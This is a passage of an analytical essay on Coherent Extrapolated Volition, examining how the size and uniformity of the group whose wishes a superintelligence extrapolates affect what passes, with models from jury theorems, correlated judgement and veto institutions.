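Survey statisticians make the same correction when they interview several people from one household. For twelve people with a correlation of 0.5, the effective size is 12 / 6.5, or about 1.8. For three hundred it is 1.99. The effective size never exceeds 1/r, which is 2 for a correlation of 0.5 and 10 for a correlation of 0.1.

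A group's effective size is the number of independent people whose average would vary as much as the group's. It is only a rough guide to the chance that a wish passes, but a reasonable one here. A wish that each person has a 10% chance of having passes 10% of the time in a base of one and 1% of the time in a base of two independent people, because both must have it. The twelve friends have an effective size of 1.8, and their 5.8% chance falls between these figures, as expected.

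The formula is meant only for smaller groups drawn from humanity. If the base is everyone alive, the share of the base that has a given wish equals the share of humanity that has it, so there is no sampling error to correct.

This also assumes that nobody chose the group's members for having the wish. If the organisers did, every member has it and it is certain to pass, whatever the size of the group. Yudkowsky supposes that the al-Qaeda programmers in his example would subordinate women to men and reduce Israel and the United States to ash. An organisation that admits people for their commitment to such aims will contain few who oppose them. Similarly, a laboratory that hires people who are excited about settling other planets will have near-unanimous support for doing so, even if its interviewers never ask about it.

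### Why the other safeguards do not help

The agreement test has several further rules, but they do little about a quirk that the whole base shares.

The AI can't detect a shared idiosyncrasy from muddle and spread, because it measures both within each person. A warrior who has wanted a glorious death since childhood, and would predictably still want it after another fifty years, is neither inconsistent nor unpredictable about it, so his wish counts in full, as do those of his 299 companions.

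Giving extra weight to "settled philosophy" is sensible when it favours a considered view over a passing mood, but it can make things worse when the group is closed. Members of a closed group can settle their philosophy early because they rarely meet anyone who would challenge it. Al-Qaeda's wish to subordinate women is backed by a developed doctrine, so it would count for more than the same wish in someone who had given it little thought.

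Giving opposition extra weight has no effect when nobody objects. Raising the threshold for actions that steer humanity into a narrow future doesn't help either, because a unanimous base with strong, clear wishes scores 1 and meets any achievable threshold. The discount for distance applies to wishes that people's present selves would find hard to understand. If the group already has the quirk, the discount is small because the wish is close to what Yudkowsky called "ground zero", a person's actual decision.

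The third condition, that people be more who they wish they were, applies each person's own standards. It can remove a quirk that conflicts with someone's ideals, as it removes Fred's plan to kill Steve, but it strengthens a quirk that fits their ideals. A Greek warrior who became more the man he wished to be might be even keener to die in battle.

The fourth condition, growing up farther together, depends most on who is in the base. Yudkowsky included it partly to capture "memetic and social forces contributing to niceness", and he thought the AI might leave out bad influences such as "the most appealing trash-talk TV show". A Catholic from Belfast would spend some of those extra years among Protestants in a world-wide base, but among other Catholics in the one-sided base. If seven members of a base of twelve have a wish that needs eight to pass, it passes if one of the others eventually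 gives way to his friends. Members could also talk each other out of a quirk, but only if somebody in the base disagrees with it.

This also affects the group of strangers. Twelve people from different continents may be independent when the AI selects them, but after fifty simulated years together they would probably have become more alike. The agreement test depends on how correlated they are after extrapolation, so the figure of three in a million is too optimistic for any small base whose members grow up together. The AI might reduce the problem by modelling the members' dealings with outsiders while still counting only the members' wishes. Yudkowsky did not discuss this, and had no need to, because his base includes every living person.

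### A narrower base makes the AI do more

Narrowing the base might let a particular quirk pass. It also leads the AI to do more overall, because the AI acts wherever it finds enough agreement, and a smaller or more uniform group agrees about more things.

The effect is clearest on questions that divide humanity exactly in half, with one half wanting something done and the other wanting it prevented. Suppose the AI acts only if two thirds of the base agree. If the base is everyone, it never acts on these questions. If the base is twelve independent people, one side gets the required eight votes 39% of the time. If the twelve people's views have a correlation of 0.5, this rises to 85%, and with a base of one person it is 100%. Each time the AI acts, it overrides the wishes of half of humanity.

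The table gives the chances for each kind of base. "Alike" means a correlation of 0.5, and all the figures assume that everyone is fully for or fully against.

| Base | 10% wish passes | 40% wish passes | Evenly split question gets settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone alive | never | never | never |
| 12 independent people | 0.0003% | 5.7% | 39% |
| 12 people who are alike | 5.8% | 31% | 85% |
| A very large group, equally alike | 4.8% | 28% | 78% |
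| One person | 10% | 40% | 100% |

The size and make-up of the base matter much less when nearly everyone agrees. Almost any twelve people would refuse to become paperclips, for example. The extra decisions a narrow base authorises are therefore mostly about things people disagree on, where the AI would do nothing if the base were worldwide.

The people in a broad base might also choose to narrow it. Yudkowsky considered a scenario in which only 20% of people turn out to be kind, and the selfish 80% might rewrite the initial dynamic to include only themselves. Under the toy rule, a proposal that all of the 80% support and all of the 20% oppose scores 0.8 − (2 × 0.2) = 0.4. Once the AI stops counting the 20%, the same proposal scores 1.

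He also imagined that the majority might make sure the other 20% grew up selfish. That would make the base uniform by changing the people in it, without excluding anyone. He called the scenario "a real possibility" but refused to add a rule against it, partly because asking humanity what it wanted would be pointless if the programmers had already fixed the answer.

### A base of one

The narrowest possible base is one person, who has no one else to agree or disagree with. With no opposition, the toy score is the strength of that person's wish multiplied by its clarity. The AI would still hold back if the person was inconsistent, unpredictable or nearly indifferent, but the only conflicts left to filter are those within one mind. For example, Fred's belief that hatred never justifies killing rules out his plan to kill Steve. If Fred had no such belief and no wish to hate less, nothing in the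 procedure would protect Steve, because Steve's own objection would not count.

In 2026, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, started a long argument there about this case with *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, a post he wrote quickly for the Inkhaven writing residency. He uses the term CEV for one man's extrapolated wishes, although there are no other people's wishes for them to agree with.

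Habryka thinks a universe shaped by Putin's extrapolated values would be much better than an empty one, or one shaped by the extrapolated values of a random non-human mammal or of a current language model left to itself. This is a narrower claim than his title might suggest. He doesn't think all minds arrive at the same values as they become wiser, and he allows that even humans might end up with very different values.

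Habryka's main reason is that much of what looks like evil in a dictator comes from the position. A ruler who depends on a small circle of supporters must buy off cronies and crush rivals, whatever he privately prefers. Habryka argues that if Putin no longer had to fear losing power, he would have no need to do these things, and he would still have friends, people he loved and a sense of beauty much like everyone else's. Habryka also thinks the route to high office selects mostly for competence, so reaching the top is only weak evidence of a cruelty that would survive reflection.

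The hardest case for this view is a ruler who would use his power to torture his enemies. Habryka accepts that some might, but he expects the damage to be limited. A ruler who hates Bob could have Bob tortured forever, and perhaps thousands of others too. To outweigh the good in the rest of a vast future, he would have to create an enormous number of new victims, such as trillions of copies of Bob, and Habryka thinks very few people would want to do that.

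One commenter on the post thought that Putin in control of such an AI would be worse than human extinction. The commenter argued that plenty of people enjoy terrorising others for its own sake. A religious zealot may want sinners to burn in hell because God wills it, but he could come to see their punishment as part of a just world and still want it after he stopped believing in God. The commenter also doubted that a vast and happy civilisation would exist to outweigh the cruelty. A selfish ruler might spend the universe's resources on prolonging his own life and keep only a small court, whose members would live and die at his whim.

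Another participant replied that cruelty could be part of ordinary human values and people could still reliably discard it when they reflect. On the small court, Habryka pointed out that most people want children and want their children to have children, which would eventually fill the universe. He was over 90% confident in Putin's case.

On 6 May another LessWrong post took the opposing view in its title, *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad*. One commenter guessed that about 1% of people have more sadism than empathy once free of outside pressure. The commenter put the risk of getting such a ruler at about 10%, because these people seek power more often than others.

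Other commenters on *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* debated whether reflection would remove the cruelty at all. One suggested that religious people might lock in their present values so that they never lost their faith. The same person imagined a Hitler who knew everything, including that his reasons for hating Jews were false, but who kept hating them because he enjoyed feeling superior. Another replied that this enjoyment depends on his believing that he is superior, and that this belief could also be corrected. On that view, a Hitler who still hated Jews would not yet be fully extrapolated.

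That reply nearly makes good values part of the definition of a completed extrapolation. It would be more convincing if someone could say in advance how much learning is enough, without checking whether the hatred has gone.

The two sides are closer on the odds than their titles suggest. Habryka allows up to a 10% chance that Putin's extrapolated values would be bad, and the commenter who estimated the risk from rulers in general also put it at about 10%. Both figures are guesses, since nobody has measured these risks. They disagree more sharply about how bad the worst case would be, and whether it would be worse than extinction.

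With a larger base, much less would depend on these guesses. Suppose that 1% of people would still have some sadistic wish after extrapolation. Under the two-thirds rule, the wish would pass 1% of the time with a base of one person chosen at random, about five times in a hundred trillion with twelve people chosen independently, and never with a base of everyone. Habryka still wants a broad base. He would rather the future reflected his own values than Putin's, but he thinks that handing it to whoever builds the AI first would encourage people to race for it.

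## What agreement shows about whether a wish is sound

The three hundred Greek warriors really do agree in wanting glorious deaths, so it is not obvious what has gone wrong when the AI grants their wish. The answer depends on what purpose their agreement serves, and Yudkowsky's writing supports two readings of that purpose.

On the constitutive reading, a group wants something when its members agree on wanting it. The warriors agree that they want glorious death, so the AI is right about what they want as a group. The mistake is acting on that answer for everyone else. On the evidential reading, agreement is a sign that a wish is free of error. One person may want something because of a mistake, but many people are less likely to have all made the same one. If so, the AI should assess how good the warriors' agreement is as evidence.

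List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, describe a similar long debate among political theorists over whether democracy should aim for outcomes that are right or fair. Epistemic democrats want the outcomes to be right, so they value voting only so far as it tracks the truth.

### Agreement as the answer

Yudkowsky comes closest to the constitutive reading when he explains why the AI must not force volitions to cohere. The goal is to ask what humankind "wants", and one possible answer is that it wants nothing in this sense. In that case there is no further answer for the AI to find, and getting one by changing the question would be cheating.

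One reader suggested that a rare individual's vision might be a much better goal than the collective one. Yudkowsky asked how the AI could know what "better" means except by looking at people's judgement. Another reader asked what happens if somebody disagrees with the result. Yudkowsky replied that "a CEV has no moral authority" and that he would have no obligation to change his opinions to match it. This suggests he did not see agreement among billions of wiser minds as strong evidence of being right. But he allowed that there might be reasons he hadn't realised, so he did not rule out learning from the result.

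On Arbital, Yudkowsky identifies what is right, for any given speaker, with the extrapolated volition of that speaker's brain. On this theory, a wish does not become more right when other people share it. So his objection to extrapolating only a small group is that it is unfair. He says programmers who extrapolated only their friends would be "jerks to everyone else", but does not suggest that they would be wrong about what their friends want.

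If the constitutive reading is correct, a better test would not help with the warriors, because the existing test already gives the right result for them. If they lived alone on an island and the AI affected nobody else, there would be nothing wrong with letting them die in battle. Their quirk becomes a problem when the AI affects people outside the base.

### Agreement as evidence

Elsewhere Yudkowsky treats agreement as a reason for trust. He wants much higher standards of predictability and coherence before "we trust the extrapolation" enough to do something we can't understand. Coherence would probably justify trust only if coherent wishes were more likely to be correct. He also guesses that the more obvious a need is, the more likely people's medium-distance volitions are to converge on it.

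He lists wrong guesses about facts and poor solutions to problems among the causes of disagreement. If such errors often cause people to disagree, agreement suggests that they haven't made them. The al-Qaeda programmers reason similarly when they recommend a worldwide base because they fear the American's mistakes.

Arbital uses an analogy from physics to explain CEV's intended role in moral disputes. Two honest scientists, Millikan and the fictional Nannikan, disagree about the mass of an electron by a factor of a million. Each would object to an AI programmed with the other's figure, and a figure in between would satisfy neither. But they could agree to let the AI work out the mass from the evidence, using rules of inference that both accept.

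This analogy works only if there is a fact for people to be right or wrong about. That fact can be whether a wish is sound, and need not be an objective moral truth. We can call a wish sound if a flawless extrapolation would preserve it, and unsound if it is present only because the AI's actual extrapolation missed a mistake. Each member of the base is then a fallible judge of whether the wish is sound.

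### Why the margin matters

The Marquis de Condorcet discovered his jury theorem in 1785. It says that if people choose independently between two answers, and each is right more than half the time, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the group grows. According to Dietrich and Spiekermann, Laplace first proved the theorem formally in 1812, and people then forgot it until the economist Duncan Black rediscovered it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes a family of such results, which support the optimistic view that crowds can be wise.

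List (2004), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, started from the other end. Given that a vote has come out a certain way, how likely is the majority to be right? If each person is right with probability p, and both answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of the majority are

(p / (1 − p))^m

where m is the margin, meaning the number of people in the majority minus the number in the minority. With p at 0.6, each supporter multiplies the odds by 1.5 and each opponent divides them by 1.5, so every opponent cancels one supporter. Only the surplus is left.

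An 8–0 vote and a 54–46 vote both have a margin of eight, so both give odds of about 26 to 1. In List's example, a jury that votes 507 to 493 has a margin of 14, while a unanimous jury of twelve has a margin of 12. If the jurors in both are equally competent, the nearly even split is the stronger evidence.

This bears on whether the agreement test should require a share of the base or a fixed number of people. The strength of the evidence depends on the margin, meaning the number of supporters minus the number of opponents. The count version of the toy rule measures this margin when supporters and opponents have equal weight. List also allowed for answers that were unlikely to begin with. If p is 0.6 and the starting probability is one in a thousand, reaching 99% confidence takes a margin of 29. A jury of 29 would have to be unanimous, but in a jury of 600, agreement among 315 people (52.5%)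 would be enough.

Requiring a fixed share of people to agree can even do harm. Suppose each person has a probability p of 60% of recognising a sound wish, and the AI requires two thirds of a very large base to agree. About 60% will support a sound wish, so the AI will almost never act on one. Yet a 60–40 split among eight billion independent judges would be overwhelming evidence that the wish is sound. List proved that large groups will almost always fail to approve a sound wish when the required share is higher than p.

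If people were independent, Yudkowsky's demand for strong agreement would be a poor way to find the truth. List mentions other reasons for demanding a large share, such as protecting minorities and making a decision legitimate. These reasons suit the constitutive reading better, and they might be the best ones where it is unclear whether there is any fact to find.

The margin result also fails unless people are equally good at recognising sound and unsound wishes, as List showed. Suppose people support 80% of sound wishes but reject only 60% of unsound ones. Each supporter then doubles the odds that a wish is sound, while each opponent divides them by three. An 8–0 vote gives odds of 256 to 1 in favour, but a 54–46 vote gives odds of about 490,000 to 1 against. When people support unsound wishes more often than they reject sound ones, an objection is stronger evidence than an endorsement.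 That would be a reason for Yudkowsky's rule that countering coherence should be easier than creating it.

### Judges who resemble one another

All of this assumes that people judge independently. Ladha (1991) relaxed that assumption in *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech and Correlated Votes*, showing that even when votes are correlated, a large majority can still be almost certain to be right if the average correlation is small enough. Free speech can keep the correlation low by exposing people to different views. The correlation might be low enough in a varied base, but probably not in a small circle of people who share their sources and their friends.

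Kaniovski (2008) found that positive correlation between votes makes a jury of similar members less competent. Adding members can make the jury worse until it reaches a certain size, after which adding more begins to help.

The beta-binomial model used earlier for pass rates can also be used to estimate how much accuracy is lost when people's judgements are correlated. Suppose each person is right 60% of the time. Among 101 independent people, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If their judgements have a correlation of 0.5, the majority is right only about 62% of the time, even in a group of unlimited size. Consulting the whole group is then barely better than asking one person, because the group's effective size is small.

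### When unanimity lowers confidence

Correlation can slow the growth of confidence or even reverse it. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) showed that extra agreement can make a conclusion less likely to be true.

The simplest case is a Roman pot dug up in Britain, which might have come from Britain or Italy. A laboratory tests the pot for a trace element found in British clay, and the test gives the wrong answer 30% of the time. In 1% of pots, however, the maker added a large amount of the element, so the test comes back positive 90% of the time wherever the pot was made. The first few positive results are good evidence that the pot is British, and confidence peaks after five. An ordinary British pot is unlikely to produce a longer run of positives, so the investigator should begin to suspect an altered pot. As the positives continue, the probability that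 the pot is British falls back towards 50%.

Gunn and colleagues then considered police identity parades, using error rates from an experiment in which 48% of witnesses failed to pick out a culprit who was present. They put the chance of picking an innocent suspect at about 13%. They also supposed that 1% of parades are so badly run that witnesses choose the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. If guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, confidence in the suspect's guilt peaks at three unanimous witnesses and never reaches 95%. If only one parade in ten thousand is biased, the peak comes at five witnesses, and ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three.

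The Sanhedrin, the high court of classical Jewish law, had a rule that fits this result. It tried ordinary capital cases with 23 judges. At least 13 had to vote for conviction, but if all 23 did, the court acquitted the defendant. The Talmud explains that the court had to wait until the next day before passing sentence, in the hope of finding new points for the defence. In the model, a unanimous verdict is more likely than a divided one to come from biased proceedings. Gunn and colleagues warn that their curves are only rough, partly because real judges talk to one another.

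Their last case is the Rabin–Miller test, which cryptographers use to check that a large number is prime. If the number isn't prime, each run of the test detects this at least three quarters of the time. Repeating the test should therefore make the risk of a mistake as small as anyone likes, and a common target is 2^−128. But a stray cosmic ray might flip one bit in the program's memory and make the program accept every number. Gunn and colleagues estimated the chance of this over a month at about 2.6 × 10^−13, more than 2^80 times the target. Repeating the test doesn't reduce this risk, because the faulty program gives the same answer every time.

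### A one per cent chance of a shared cause

The same reasoning applies to extrapolated volitions. Suppose that each member of a base is right about whether a wish is sound 60% of the time, and that sound and unsound were equally likely beforehand. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance of a shared cause that makes everyone support the wish, whether it is sound or not. They might all have grown up with the same heroic poems, for example, and the AI might not have corrected for the effect. If all n members support the wish, the odds that it is sound are

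(0.99 × 0.6^n + 0.01) / (0.99 × 0.4^n + 0.01)

The top line is the chance of unanimous support if the wish is sound, and the bottom line is the chance if it is not.

| Members, all in favour | Odds if they are certainly independent | Odds with a 1% chance of a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 3 | 3.4 to 1 | 3.1 to 1 |
| 5 | 7.6 to 1 | 4.3 to 1 |
| 8 | 26 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 |
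| 12 | 130 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 20 | 3,300 to 1 | 1.0 to 1 |

Unanimity is most convincing with five people. With twelve, it is almost no evidence that a wish is sound, because twelve independent judges would all support a sound wish only about 0.2% of the time. A shared cause is also unlikely, at 1%, but it is a much better explanation for their agreement.

In this model, one dissenter rules out the shared cause, so an 11–1 vote gives odds of 58 to 1. But a real upbringing leaves a few people unmoved. If the shared cause instead gives each person a 95% chance of agreeing, a 12–0 vote gives odds of about 1.4 to 1, an 11–1 vote 5.6 to 1, a 10–2 vote 19 to 1, and a 9–3 vote 11 to 1. The agreement test would still rank 12–0 highest. The toy rule, which counts opposition double, scores 12–0 at 1 and 10–2 at only 0.5, although 10–2 is better evidence that the wish is sound.

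The fall in confidence depends heavily on how good the judges are. If each is right 90% of the time, agreement among twelve still gives odds of about 29 to 1 that the wish is sound, since good judges would often be unanimous without any shared cause. Unanimity is suspicious only where independent people would probably differ. Nearly everyone would recognise that becoming paperclips is bad, so unanimity about that should not worry anyone. Even perfect judges could not take the odds above 100 to 1, because 1% of the time everyone would support an unsound wish anyway.

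For a uniform base, the chance of a shared cause is probably higher than 1%. If it is 10%, unanimity is most convincing in a group of three, and even then the odds are only 1.9 to 1.

A shared cause need not be a bad influence. Gunn and colleagues point out that if 80% of the altered pots were British, a long run of positive results would leave the probability at 80% instead of 50%. Similarly, if the warriors' upbringing gave them sound wishes four times out of five, their agreement would end up giving odds of 4 to 1 that a wish was sound. Their agreement could be no more reliable than their upbringing, however many warriors the AI consulted.

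### Independent routes to the same answer

Philosophers of science make a related argument about robustness. A result is robust if different methods lead to it. The biologist Richard Levins argued in 1966 that every mathematical model of nature simplifies, but that a result is more credible if it follows from several models that simplify in different ways, because their errors are then unlikely to explain the agreement. The philosopher William Wimsatt developed the idea in the 1980s and warned that apparent robustness can be an illusion. Several models had implied that natural selection between groups rarely matters, but they shared assumptions that made this result likely.

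By this standard, CEV has a problem with large bases as well as small ones. The members may start out very different, but the same AI extrapolates them all, gives them the same facts and probably presents many of the same arguments. If the AI is wrong about what thinking faster would do to a person, the mistake affects everyone, and the whole of humanity might agree because of it, just as a primality test run repeatedly on one faulty machine can keep giving the same wrong answer.

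Yudkowsky thought such a fault could arise if the AI had to use simplified models of people, because models that were too detailed might themselves be conscious. He worried that this restriction could create systematic biases, for example on the moral question of which simulations count as conscious. A varied base protects against quirks of upbringing because they differ between its members, but it doesn't protect against a bias that the method introduces into every member's model.

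Agreement is also weaker evidence when programmers try several definitions of what humanity wants until one produces it. If extrapolated volitions do not cohere, Yudkowsky would let the programmers try more than one plausible definition, but only a few. On Arbital, he warns against trying a dozen, because the one that finally produced agreement would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were hidden. Suppose a flawed definition has a 5% chance of producing agreement by accident. The chance that at least one does so is 14% with three flawed definitions and 46% with twelve.

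### What extrapolation corrects

One objection is that extrapolated people are much better judges than jurors or witnesses, because they have learned the relevant facts and had time to think. Extrapolation would therefore raise p and remove many shared causes, such as a false belief that a feast awaits the brave, so agreement afterwards should be stronger evidence than agreement in an ordinary vote.

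This is a good reply for errors of fact. But no one knows how much extrapolation would help, since it could also make people more alike. And if it worked perfectly, every surviving wish would be sound by definition, so there would be no errors left for agreement to detect.

That would not eliminate idiosyncrasies. Yudkowsky's selfish majority, who would allow torture, need not be wrong about any fact; they may understand exactly what the victims would feel and not care. On Arbital, he stipulates that any reasonable extrapolation would leave such people selfish. By the minority's own standards, the majority would then not be wiser, so the minority could not defer to it as a wiser judge of a shared question. The majority's size would not be evidence that the minority had made a mistake.

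The comparison with physics fails here. If Millikan and Nannikan disagree, at least one of them is wrong, because they are measuring the same electron. But Yudkowsky concedes on Arbital that people probably do not all have the same moral questions built into them. Two people whose extrapolated wishes differ may both have answered correctly, each by their own standards. Other people's objections can still stop the warriors from imposing glorious death on everyone, but those objections don't necessarily mean the warriors are mistaken about what they want for themselves.

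## Why a broad base may agree on little

The outsiders who would stop the warriors from imposing glorious death on everyone could also stop things that nearly everyone would welcome. Consulting more people brings in more objectors, and some of them will object to good proposals. An AI that consulted all of humanity and took every objection seriously might do almost nothing.

### One objector in a hundred

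Suppose that any one strong objection is enough to block the AI. If each person objects with probability v, independently of the others, a proposal survives among N people with probability

(1 − v)^N

If only 1% of people would object to a proposal (v = 1%), it survives about 89% of the time among 12 people, 37% among 100 and 0.004% among 1,000. In a base of eight billion, about eighty million people would object. For the proposal to have an even chance of surviving there, v would have to be about one in 11.5 billion, which means fewer than one expected objector in the whole base.

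No proposal is likely to be that popular, even one to stop a machine from turning people into paperclips. Some people think humanity should die out. If one person in a thousand still thought so after extrapolation, eight million people would veto the proposal.

Uniform groups mostly avoid this problem. The beta-binomial model used earlier for pass rates also gives the chance that nobody objects when members resemble one another. In the table, the average rate of objection is always 1%, and r is the correlation between members.

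| Size of group | Independent | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 89% | 92% | 97% |
| 100 | 37% | 79% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 65% | 93% |

A thousand people who are very much alike can nearly always agree unanimously, because when one of them objects, many of the others do too. Most such groups contain no objectors, and a few contain many. A strict agreement rule therefore barely restrains groups of similar people, even though their idiosyncratic values most need checking. Its main effect is on a varied base, where such values are already unlikely to pass.

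One commenter on *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic* considered giving everyone a veto and requiring the AI to negotiate with anyone who used it. The commenter thought this would be "pretty safe, but also nearly useless".

Requiring a share of the base to agree avoids the problem, because objections no longer accumulate as the base grows. If 99% of people fully support a proposal and 1% fully oppose it, the toy rule with opposition counted double gives 0.99 − 0.02 = 0.97, whether the base has a hundred members or eight billion.

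This puts small minorities at risk. With a threshold of 0.5, about 83% of people must agree, so the AI could overrule almost a sixth of humanity, or 1.3 billion people, however strongly they objected. The rule still protects small groups when the majority cares only a little, as when 3% of people were enough to stop the music in the streets, but not when the majority cares a great deal.

Raising the weight on opposition would help them only if the weight were enormous. If a people of ten million, about 0.125% of humanity, fully opposed something that everyone else fully wanted, their opposition would have to count about 800 times as much as support to block it, even with a threshold of zero. Any other ten million people would then have the same power, so a faction that wanted everyone to go on dying of old age could stop the AI, just as a people defending its language could.

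### The two costs of a decision rule

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock analysed this trade-off in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) by asking what voting rule a person would choose before knowing which decisions the group would face. The more agreement a rule requires, the less harm the person can expect from others' decisions. Under unanimity they can expect none, because they can veto anything harmful. But reaching a decision also takes more time and effort as more people have to agree, and takes the most under unanimity. The best rule minimises the sum of the expected harm and the effort of deciding. It need not be a simple majority, and it can differ from one kind of decision to another. For a similar reason, Yudkowsky wanted more agreement for actions that close off more of the future.

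Much of the difficulty of reaching unanimity comes from bargaining, because anyone whose consent is essential can hold out for a better deal. A superintelligence that could read people's extrapolated wishes would not have to bargain with them, and it could compare billions of wishes quickly. But some people would still sincerely object, and whenever an objection blocked the AI from acting, people would lose the help it could have given. For CEV, this lost help is probably a larger drawback of requiring unanimity than the effort of reaching it.

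Buchanan and Tullock also thought that a uniform community could use a stricter rule than a varied community, because its members reach agreement easily. They added that a uniform community needs a strict rule less, since people who want the same things seldom harm one another by voting. Both points concern the rule's effects on members. Three hundred Greek warriors could adopt unanimity with almost no difficulty, but the rule would not protect outsiders affected by their decisions.

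A rule that requires only two-thirds agreement, rather than unanimity, can be unstable. Suppose a third of people rank three plans A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. An AI that switched plans whenever two thirds of people preferred the alternative would move from A to C, then to B, then back to A, and never settle on a plan.

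Andrew Caplin and Barry Nalebuff found conditions that rule this out, in *On 64%-Majority Rule* (1988). They described each possible policy as a point in a space with n dimensions, one for each issue. Everyone has an ideal point and prefers policies closer to it. The density of ideal points must also be concave, which roughly means that people are spread around a common centre and thin out away from it, with no separate camps. Under these assumptions, the largest majority that any rival can win against the average person's ideal is

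1 − (n / (n + 1))^n

This is 50% with one issue and about 56% with two, and it never exceeds 1 − 1/e, or about 63.2%, however many issues there are. A rule that requires 64% therefore always has at least one policy that no other policy can defeat, and it does not produce cycles.

Stability under the agreement test therefore doesn't require near-unanimity. But the assumption of a common centre excludes the cases that make a broad base difficult, such as two hostile religions or the three groups in the example above, whose views are too far apart. The theorem also guarantees only that fewer than 64% of people will prefer any one alternative once the central policy is in place, not that 64% will want to move to it from wherever they are now.

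### How consensus works in Antarctica

Some real institutions give every member a veto, including the Antarctic Treaty's consultative meetings. *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (van Elteren and Kleshnina, 2026) draws its evidence from these meetings. In its model, a member can support a proposal, stand aside or veto it, and the proposal passes if nobody vetoes. Each proposal has a "bite" between 0 and 1, which measures how much it demands of the members it affects. Each member has a largest bite it will let pass, and the lowest of these limits applies to the whole group.

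A new member can lower the group's limit or leave it unchanged, but cannot raise it. If 49 countries would accept a bite of 0.8 and one would accept only 0.1, the group's limit is 0.1, the same as if all fifty would accept only 0.1. If each member's limit is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the others, the limit for a group of N members averages 1 / (N + 1), which is a third for two members, 0.08 for twelve and 0.001 for a thousand.

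A group can still agree as it grows, because proposers can keep weakening their proposals. The unanimity formula above leaves this out because it assumes a fixed proposal. An AI that consulted everyone might find many proposals that they all accept, but all too weak to matter.

In the Antarctic records, proposals to revise an existing arrangement passed more often than proposals to create a new one. Van Elteren and Kleshnina could classify 366 of the 1,595 working papers that governments submitted from 1991 to 2025 as one or the other. The meeting that received the proposal adopted 80% of the revisions (220 of 276) but only 38% of the new arrangements. The gap shrank from 42 percentage points to 28 after the researchers adjusted for the period, the agenda route and whether the paper concerned a particular site.

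The records show outright non-agreement for only 7% of the new proposals. Meetings deferred or referred 30% and agreed to another 24% without adopting a formal instrument. Many passed later. Among the proposals that could be followed for two meetings, 97% of revisions and 83% of new arrangements succeeded, and the remaining gap could be due to chance under some ways of matching the papers.

Emperor penguins are the clearest case. In 2022 all but one member of the treaty's environmental committee supported special protection for the species, but the committee could not recommend it without unanimous support. In 2025 China co-proposed a revised plan for managing one penguin colony, at Amanda Bay, and the meeting adopted it. The plan dated from 2008, and the old version could have stayed in force if the revision had failed. China still opposed special protection for the whole species, and the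 question remained open in 2026.

A veto rule thus seems to favour whatever a group has already accepted. This would matter for CEV, since most of what a superintelligence could offer would be new. The evidence for the pattern is moderate, however, because it may have other causes. The treaty requires regular reviews of many management plans, new proposals may be more demanding, and only arrangements that once passed can come up for revision. The researchers also noticed the pattern before they measured it.

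Treaty parties bargain strategically, too, and extrapolated volitions would not. In the model, a member's limit is

(b + c + L) / g

where b is what the member gains from any decision passing, c is the cost of casting a veto, L is the future cooperation it would lose by doing so, and g is the harm that a full-strength proposal would do it. If b is 0.1, c is 0.2, L is 0.3 and g is 1, the member will tolerate a bite of up to 0.6. Somebody whose volition the AI reads directly pays nothing for objecting and fears no retaliation. Without c and L, the limit drops to 0.1. On the other hand, a government may block something it could live with to win a concession elsewhere, and an AI that knew what people really wanted could ignore such bluffs. Antarctica can't tell us which effect would be larger.

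### The case for asking Nobel laureates

If broad agreement is hard to find, the programmers could consult fewer people. The LessWrong user Phlebas made the fullest case for this in 2011, in *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic*. Phlebas suggested consulting living Nobel laureates, preferably excluding Peace Prize winners, but conceded that everyone alive was a more natural group for people to settle on.

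One argument for a fairly uniform group is that it would make it easier to get any result at all. Phlebas thought this mattered for safety as well as convenience, because every extra difficulty delays a careful project and gives somebody less careful more time to finish a dangerous AI first.

Phlebas also worried about losing the finest human values. Love is nearly universal, so it would survive in a base of everyone. But the pleasure scientists take in understanding the real world might be lost among the simpler wishes of billions. The result could be a future of nothing but endless pleasure, which Phlebas considered ignoble though not evil. Phlebas saw a base of people with refined values as insurance against this. Extrapolation might lead an uneducated tribesman to the same values as a laureate, but Phlebas didn't want to rely on the programmers doing it that well.

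A broad base also creates a practical problem, because the AI would need detailed information about every mind in it before it could act for anyone. Scanning one brain might be possible long before anyone could afford to scan seven billion, and some people would refuse. If the programmers overcame these obstacles, perhaps by force, and the AI then found no agreement and shut down, few people would want to try again. A failed attempt with the laureates would waste only money and the laureates' time.

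On safety in the narrower sense, Phlebas admitted that a small group might come under the influence of one person or ideology. But Yudkowsky thought it possible that most of humanity would turn out selfish, and Phlebas had more confidence in people who had devoted their lives to science. Phlebas considered the unfairness of leaving everyone else out trivial compared with the joy and suffering at stake, especially since the first procedure might later result in everyone being included.

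Readers criticized nearly every step. One pointed out that laureates differ from other people mainly in intelligence, and that CEV already asks what people would want if they were more intelligent. This reader also saw no reason to expect great scientists to be unusually good people. Another worried about what might go wrong with a group of people who had similar backgrounds and ideologies and "unusually large egos".

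Another suggestion was to choose the base by lottery. This would solve the practical problem very well, because on any question, the share of support among ten thousand people drawn at random would almost always be within about 1.3 percentage points of the share in humanity. But it would not make agreement easier, because a fair sample disagrees about as much as the population does. Phlebas replied that some people would refuse to take part, and proposed either mixing a select group with random people or letting volunteers enter the lottery, though volunteers would no longer be a fair sample.

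A reader worried that the laureates' AI might be hostile to the people left out. Phlebas answered that including everyone protects a small group only if the AI is very sensitive to small groups' wishes, and that such an AI would probably produce little or nothing. If the AI is less sensitive, the small group depends on other people's goodwill, much as it would if only the laureates had a say.

The calculations above support part of this answer. No setting of the toy rule lets ten million people block anything they hate while still allowing everything that 99% of people want. But the rule can protect larger minorities. If the base includes everyone and the threshold is 0.5, any determined sixth of humanity has a veto, and the world's Christians and its Muslims are each numerous enough to use it. A base of laureates gives most Christians and Muslims no say.

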